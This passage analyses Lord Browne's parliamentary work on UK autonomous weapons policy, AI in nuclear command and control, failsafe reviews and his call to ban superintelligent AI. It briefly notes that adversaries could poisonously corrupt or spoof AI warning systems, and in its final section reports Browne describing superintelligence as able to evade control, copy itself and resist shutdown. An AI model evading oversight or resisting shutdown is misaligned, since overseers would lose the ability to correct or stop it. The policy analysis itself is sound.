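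Browne's third subject was the treaty talks. He had left for a debate in the chamber by the time Hamilton asked whether the government could regulate autonomous weapons without defining them. Cartlidge said they were not necessarily difficult to define, but that a very rigid definition "could have unintended consequences". He then read out the American definition, which he called helpful. Lincoln added that in principle a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it did not constrain too much.

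An earlier answer did more to explain the ministry's caution. Cartlidge had described Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. He said it was not fully autonomous because a commander has to switch it on. It would be if it "could just choose to come on and engage". The American definition depends on what a weapon can do after someone activates it, whereas Cartlidge's test was whether anyone had to activate it at all. By his test, almost nothing counts as fully autonomous, which is close to the 2017 manual's position.

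### The committee's answer

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. It found that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to form policy and to take a full part in international discussions. Other states had adopted flexible wording that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee saw "no good reason" why Britain could not do the same.

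It proposed two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon system would be one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. A partially autonomous one would have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement. Phalanx in its automatic mode arguably falls into the first category, as does the radar-hunting munition if there are people at the radar. Under these definitions, ministers would have found it hard to keep saying that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

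The committee accepted that a minimum level of human control was hard to set because it depends on the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon is used. It still wanted humans to have control at every stage from design to deployment, above all in selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted operators to know enough about a system to override it.

UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* made recommendations on Parliament that were close to what Browne had been asking for since 2021. The committee recommended that ministers give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise the policy, and wrote that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". It also recommended that they publish annual spending on military AI and show Parliament that their legal reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after deployment. The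 committee accepted the aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible", but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality".

### The refusal

The government replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". Its main reason, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), was that people in the debate about autonomous weapons tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new law banning some of these weapons. The ministry called this a threat to British defence interests, particularly with Russia at war in Ukraine, because adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back responsible states while ignoring the rules themselves.

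It also objected on technical grounds that the committee's wording covered what a weapon could do, whatever controls its users applied. A ban might therefore apply to a system capable of acting autonomously even if commanders had prevented it from doing so.

The response was more favourable on other points. The government committed to "meaningful human control", which it said it would achieve through context-appropriate human involvement. It agreed that operators needed proper training, and that a weapon should have another legal review if an update materially changed it. It promised to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel. It would not promise annual spending figures, because AI is built into larger programmes and its cost is hard to separate, as it would be for the AI in a smartphone. It told Parliament that it would share classified matters through "appropriate mechanisms", but did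 not name any.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, and Browne devoted his whole speech to the definition. He objected to the ministry's explanation that terms such as autonomous weapon "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", which reminded him of the "evasive dexterity" that the essayist William Hazlitt had criticised in William Pitt's oratory. Making policy without a definition, he said, was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and "whose very existence is merely a rumour". He argued that ministers could adopt a provisional definition and change it as the technology changed, so that everyone would know what they currently thought. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2024) also records him citing Mariarosaria Taddeo's warning to the committee that loose definitions let unscrupulous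 states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

Browne's charge of evasion was fair as a response to the sentence he quoted, which explains nothing. But he did not address the much franker explanation the government had given two months earlier, that the ministry feared a definition would lead to a treaty. He could hardly have called that fear baseless, since he wanted both a definition and a treaty.

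The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who replied, repeated the government's case against a definition. International humanitarian law already governed these weapons, he said, so defining them would not make their use any more lawful, and states that flouted the law could use a definition to constrain those that obeyed it. He said the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a weapon's life. According to Parallel Parliament (2024), he said Britain would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". He treated involvement and control as the same thing, which critics dispute.

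### Would a definition do any harm?

Earl Attlee, a Conservative, said in the debate that a definition might leave out developments nobody had anticipated. The ministry had also warned that a narrow definition could soon go out of date. These are good reasons not to name particular technologies, but the committee's wording describes what a weapon does. The American definition, written in 2012, does the same, and the Pentagon kept its substance when it revised the policy in 2023. Browne had accepted in 2021 that a report on this subject would age quickly, but a definition that ministers can amend is less likely to become outdated.

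The American example also weakens the argument that a definition leads to a ban. The United States has had one for well over a decade and still opposes a binding treaty. In March 2023 Britain joined the United States in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapon systems. Cartlidge told the committee that their joint submission referred to the American definition, even though the British government would not adopt that definition domestically.

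The ministry's point about underlying potential is stronger. Many modern weapons have an autonomous mode that their users may never switch on, and a ban on everything capable of autonomy would cover lawful defensive systems such as Phalanx. But the committee had asked for a ban only on systems that could not comply with IHL. The wording could also be narrowed to cover weapons only as their users operate them, which would exclude a weapon whose autonomous mode they had disabled.

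### Policy under Labour

Labour's front bench had largely sided with the committee in April 2024, three months before the party entered government. Baroness Anderson said, "Defence is rarely an ideal area for ambiguity," and wanted Britain to agree a broad definition with its allies or, failing that, a common framework.

In November 2024 the ministry published the guidance on dependable AI that Conservative ministers had promised. Lincoln had told the committee that the guidance would make developers analyse hazards, including failures in the data, and would set up a process to verify the results.

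The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for an immediate shift towards autonomy and AI in Britain's conventional forces. One of its three lead reviewers was General Sir Richard Barrons, whom Browne had quoted in 2022 as saying that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons". The government accepted the review's recommendations and promised a "digital targeting web", a network connecting sensors to weapons, by 2027. The review did not take up the committee's two definitions. The definition remains unsettled in Geneva, where Britain will need a view on which weapons any new rules should cover.

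## What did he seek on AI and nuclear command and control?

Ministers have promised human control of nuclear weapons regardless of context. Baroness Goldie made that promise in the House of Lords on 6 March 2023, when Lord Reid, Browne's predecessor as Defence Secretary, asked about AI. Browne had begun the exchange, but he wanted a failsafe review, a search of Britain's nuclear weapons, warning systems and command chain for ways that error or interference could lead to the weapons being used.

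### From the warning to the order

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American nuclear orders have to reach bombers, submarines and missile silos. British orders have to reach only submarines, but Britain's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) go through the same stages, from warning and assessment to the decision and the order.

The chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. Software has to distinguish a missile from a space launch or a patch of sunlight. Machine learning might do this better than older programs, and it could compare more sensors at once than a shift of officers can. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that AI could make Cold War-style close calls less likely, but points out that these programs need large amounts of accurate data, and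 nobody has any from a nuclear war. Engineers must rely on tests and simulations, so the software may fail in situations unlike any of them. An enemy could also poison the training data so that the software misses a real missile or reports one that doesn't exist.

Officers then have to decide whether to believe the warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the warning, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, but he spared them from having to decide within minutes.

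Petrov could overrule the computer because he had a second source of information and some idea of how the computer might go wrong. AI could deprive an officer of both. If software merges satellite and radar data into a single estimate, the radar no longer provides an independent check. If nobody can explain the estimate, the officer has little basis for questioning it, and people tend to trust a machine's answer anyway. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that the systems now entering service in all nine nuclear-armed states are faster, more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console. Secrecy makes this broad claim hard to check. But the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral"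 to the command's mission.

An American president might have about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian land-based missile and 15 to respond to one from a submarine. AI could save some of that time by sorting reports and setting out options. The president could use the extra minutes to think, or the armed forces could come to expect a faster answer. Britain is under less pressure, because a submarine at sea should survive an attack and the prime minister does not have to fire before the missiles land. However, the British radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire also supplies the American warning system, so an error there could reduce the time an American president has to decide.

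When the order goes out, AI could route it around damaged links or spot an intruder in the network. But a fault could block a genuine order or, much worse, pass on a false one. The Arms Control Association also warns about American plans to join nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy might attack the network to disrupt a conventional campaign, and Washington might conclude that its nuclear forces were the target.

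*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to let a computer decide to launch. It cites an American law that calls for a human in the loop and a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi. The argument is probably right, but it doesn't cover the stages before a launch decision, such as early warning. In 1983, Soviet satellites with no authority to launch anything falsely reported an American missile attack.

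### The failsafe question

NTI, of which Browne was then vice chair, had campaigned for failsafe reviews since early 2020. The precedent was an independent review of US nuclear command and control in the early 1990s, which the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, asked the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead. Sam Nunn, then a senator, strongly supported it. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the government later made improvements that her committee had identified. NTI (2026) also notes that circumstances were very different in 1992, when the committee reported and the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared.

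These safeguards are often simple. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists coded locks that block a weapon from firing, physical safety switches, and rules that stop any one person from launching alone. A British review would also have to consider that, by most published accounts, the Trident submarines carry no coded lock that London must release, because the crew has to be able to fire if London has been destroyed.

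NTI worked with Congress to secure Section 1644 of the defence authorisation act for 2022, which required the US Defense Secretary to charter a new independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The Biden administration announced the study in October 2022.

Browne asked Goldie what she thought of the American plan and whether Britain would do the same. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records that she declined to comment on an ally's review and expressed "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent. Browne then pointed out that a week earlier, at the Conference on Disarmament, a Foreign Office minister had promised transparency and concrete steps to reduce nuclear risk. He said the American review was such a step because it aimed to reduce the chance of a blunder or miscalculation, "particularly from cyber threats". He wanted Britain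 and France to commission their own reviews, and asked whether Rishi Sunak would raise this with President Macron that Friday.

Goldie did not answer the question about Macron. She described Britain's programme for checking its warheads, its internal and external regulators, and its joint research with France, and noted that the United States had not held such a review since about 1991. Her answer was somewhat persuasive, since a country that inspects its weapons continuously may have less need of an inquiry every 30 years. But checking warheads does not prevent false warnings. Reid drew this distinction, saying that the issue was not the engineering safety of the systems. He reminded Goldie that people had stepped in to avert nuclear disaster before, and asked her to ensure that complexity and growing reliance on AI did not weaken their ability to do so.

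Browne had not mentioned AI that day, but she replied that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", Britain would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. She also encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same.

Lord Coaker, then Labour's defence spokesman in the Lords, also pressed her. He quoted what he said was an American description of the review as "an historic opportunity to reduce the risk of nuclear use". The same words appear in a fact sheet by NTI, which suggests how much NTI had shaped the discussion.

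The American review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Browne had called it a public review, but outsiders can learn little from a briefing. NTI has since held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan.

### The prohibition that the committee wanted

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee took evidence on nuclear weapons on 15 June 2023. Browne attended, but its transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), contains no question from him. Christopher King of the UN's disarmament office told members that AI could be used to "spoof, hack or even deepfake" a warning system into reporting an attack. He doubted that anyone could verify or enforce a ban on AI in nuclear command, but thought a shared commitment by all nuclear-armed states would still build confidence.

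James Johnson, a strategy lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, reviewed the arguments over a bill in the US Congress to block nuclear launches by autonomous AI. He was persuaded by one objection, that Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate if the United States ruled out AI in advance. He also wrongly called Britain's position an "AI-free nuclear pledge".

In its report that December, the committee asked the government to "lead international efforts to achieve a prohibition" on AI in NC3. In its reply two months later, the Ministry of Defence repeated the promise Goldie had given Reid. It said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment and would keep discussing AI-related strategic risks with them. It did not say whether it accepted the recommendation.

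Goldie's promise is much weaker than the committee's prohibition. Suppose AI misreads a satellite image and reports an attack, officers trust it, and the prime minister orders retaliation. Humans would still have had political control, because an elected leader made the decision, whereas the prohibition would have kept AI out of the warning system. Goldie even allowed for AI in strategic systems, and promised only that humans would remain in political control.

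A complete prohibition could rule out software that protects communications from hackers or catches a false alarm that tired officers would miss. States would also have to agree on what counts as AI, since warning systems have used automated signal processing for decades. A narrower rule could allow such software but require that officers always have a source of warning that does not depend on AI, as Petrov did.

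Britain had already made a commitment that comes closer to this in 2022, when it joined the United States and France in promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and assessment, which a commitment to human political control does not. The 2022 commitment would still allow AI to do much of the work if people remained involved and in control.

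### Labour's answers and the UN vote

Labour ministers have kept to the narrower wording. In February 2025 Lord West asked who was working on AI in nuclear command and whether the government had commissioned research into high-risk uses. Coaker, by then the minister, answered in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. He gave no details about nuclear command and repeated Goldie's promise almost word for word.

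James Cartlidge, who had defended the previous government's policy before the committee, later, when in opposition, asked whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or informed nuclear policy. The defence minister Luke Pollard would not say, because disclosure "would prejudice the capability, security and effectiveness of the Armed Forces", as Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal.

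Britain then voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of NC3, including systems that contain AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that those systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It does not prohibit AI, and it notes the commitment Britain and France had made. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and three others. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

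The three Western nuclear powers had explained their opposition in committee on 31 October. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they said the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and they restated their 2022 commitment. The resolution discusses benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits the possibility that AI could catch a false alarm. But that seems a weak reason to vote against a demand for human control, when Britain could have abstained. The British government refuses to discuss the subject at home, so it may have found the request for published policies harder to accept. The resolution put the matter on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

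### What his organisations said about AI

Browne emphasised cyber attack in 2023, as did the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a group of former officials he helps to lead. A week before his question in the Lords, the group's *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"* (2023) called on every nuclear state to review its systems. It warned of false alarms and hackers but did not mention AI. Two years later, the group's *Three essential steps for reversing the slide to nuclear war* (2025) said that AI and cyber threats had compounded the danger.

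By February 2026, AI came before cyber attack. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a European Leadership Network joint statement that Browne co-convened, warned that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. Its signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army. They asked the five recognised nuclear powers to consider a joint statement supporting failsafe measures, and argued that states could strengthen their own safeguards without a treaty or inspections. This makes reviews of those safeguards easier to start than a ban on AI, though outsiders cannot tell whether a review was any good.

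The ELN had also studied AI in nuclear command directly. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found that the British government insisted on human political control in official documents but did not explore in them how AI might be used in nuclear weapons systems. Public debate was much more limited than on autonomous weapons, and a small group of experts dominated it. The paper, which Browne did not write, was one of four on nuclear powers' thinking, funded by the US State Department's arms control bureau.

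### The request for a debate

On 4 February 2026, less than three weeks before he retired, Browne spoke in a Lords discussion of Keir Starmer's visit to China and Japan. He complained that ministers routinely refused to answer questions about nuclear weapons, often "for obvious reasons". Yet Starmer had told the Commons two days earlier that he and President Xi had discussed how to "derisk the risk" from these weapons.

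Browne also reminded the House that in 2022 Britain and the other four recognised nuclear powers had promised to strengthen their measures against unauthorised or unintended use. The Conservative government had reaffirmed that promise in 2024. He asked Baroness Smith, the Leader of the Lords, to persuade the government to make time for a debate. He said the request was "wholly altruistic" because he would have retired by then. He did not mention AI.

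Smith praised his work and said the government would do more with China on non-proliferation and strategic stability. According to Hansard's *China and Japan* (2026), she would not promise a debate, because scheduling was a matter for the Chief Whip, but said she would pass on his comments. The request was modest, since Parliament could debate who reviews the safeguards, and how often, without being told how launch orders reach submarines.

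### From nuclear weapons to superintelligence

As he left the Lords, Browne called for a ban on superintelligent AI in a RUSI commentary, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He described such AI as vastly more capable than people in every domain and able to evade their control. He wrote that for much of his career he had thought nuclear war the greatest danger facing humanity, but that he now saw a threat "analogous in scale".

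Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argued that AI scientists are saying the opposite today, because they see no way to control a system more intelligent than people. A nuclear weapon is also "an instrument rather than an agent", since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He wrote that the world had avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck, even with people in command, and could not count on the same luck with a technology beyond its control.

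The comparison with 1945 supports caution more than it supports Browne's certainty. Physicists could estimate the risk then because they understood the reactions involved, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. The risk is therefore unknown, which is alarming, but this does not show that it is high. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Browne cites, warn of extinction, while other researchers think that people could keep such systems under control.

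The commentary's best point is its distinction between an instrument and an agent, but that distinction also limits what nuclear history can teach. Deterrence and arms control both assume that someone commands the weapon and can be frightened or persuaded. If nobody commands a superintelligent system, governments can act only before a company builds it. This is why Browne wants a ban instead of a treaty to manage its use.

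He proposed that Britain ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. In 2008 he had thought it too soon for any recognised nuclear power to disarm alone. The two positions are compatible because, unlike nuclear weapons, superintelligence is something Britain does not yet have. But most of the leading developers are abroad, so a British ban would achieve little unless other countries followed.

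Browne thought they should be able to agree, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government may believe it can control the technology, or fear that a rival will build it first. Every government also has an interest in avoiding nuclear war, yet nine states still have nuclear weapons. Verification would be difficult for the same reason as with autonomous weapons. Inspectors might find the large data centres that the most powerful systems need, but would still have to establish what was running inside them.

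On 26 January, weeks before he retired, Browne asked whether existing regulation was adequate, given that many AI developers had themselves requested tighter controls. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd, the minister, agreed that regulators needed the capacity and expertise to keep up and said the AI Security Institute was giving them the information they needed, but she did not give Browne the assurance he had asked for.

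Three days later, she closed a debate on superintelligence without mentioning a moratorium. She said in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that the government was prepared to take further action, but she would not speculate about legislation. She said most AI systems would still be regulated "at the point of use". Browne's proposal would apply earlier, while a company was still developing the system.
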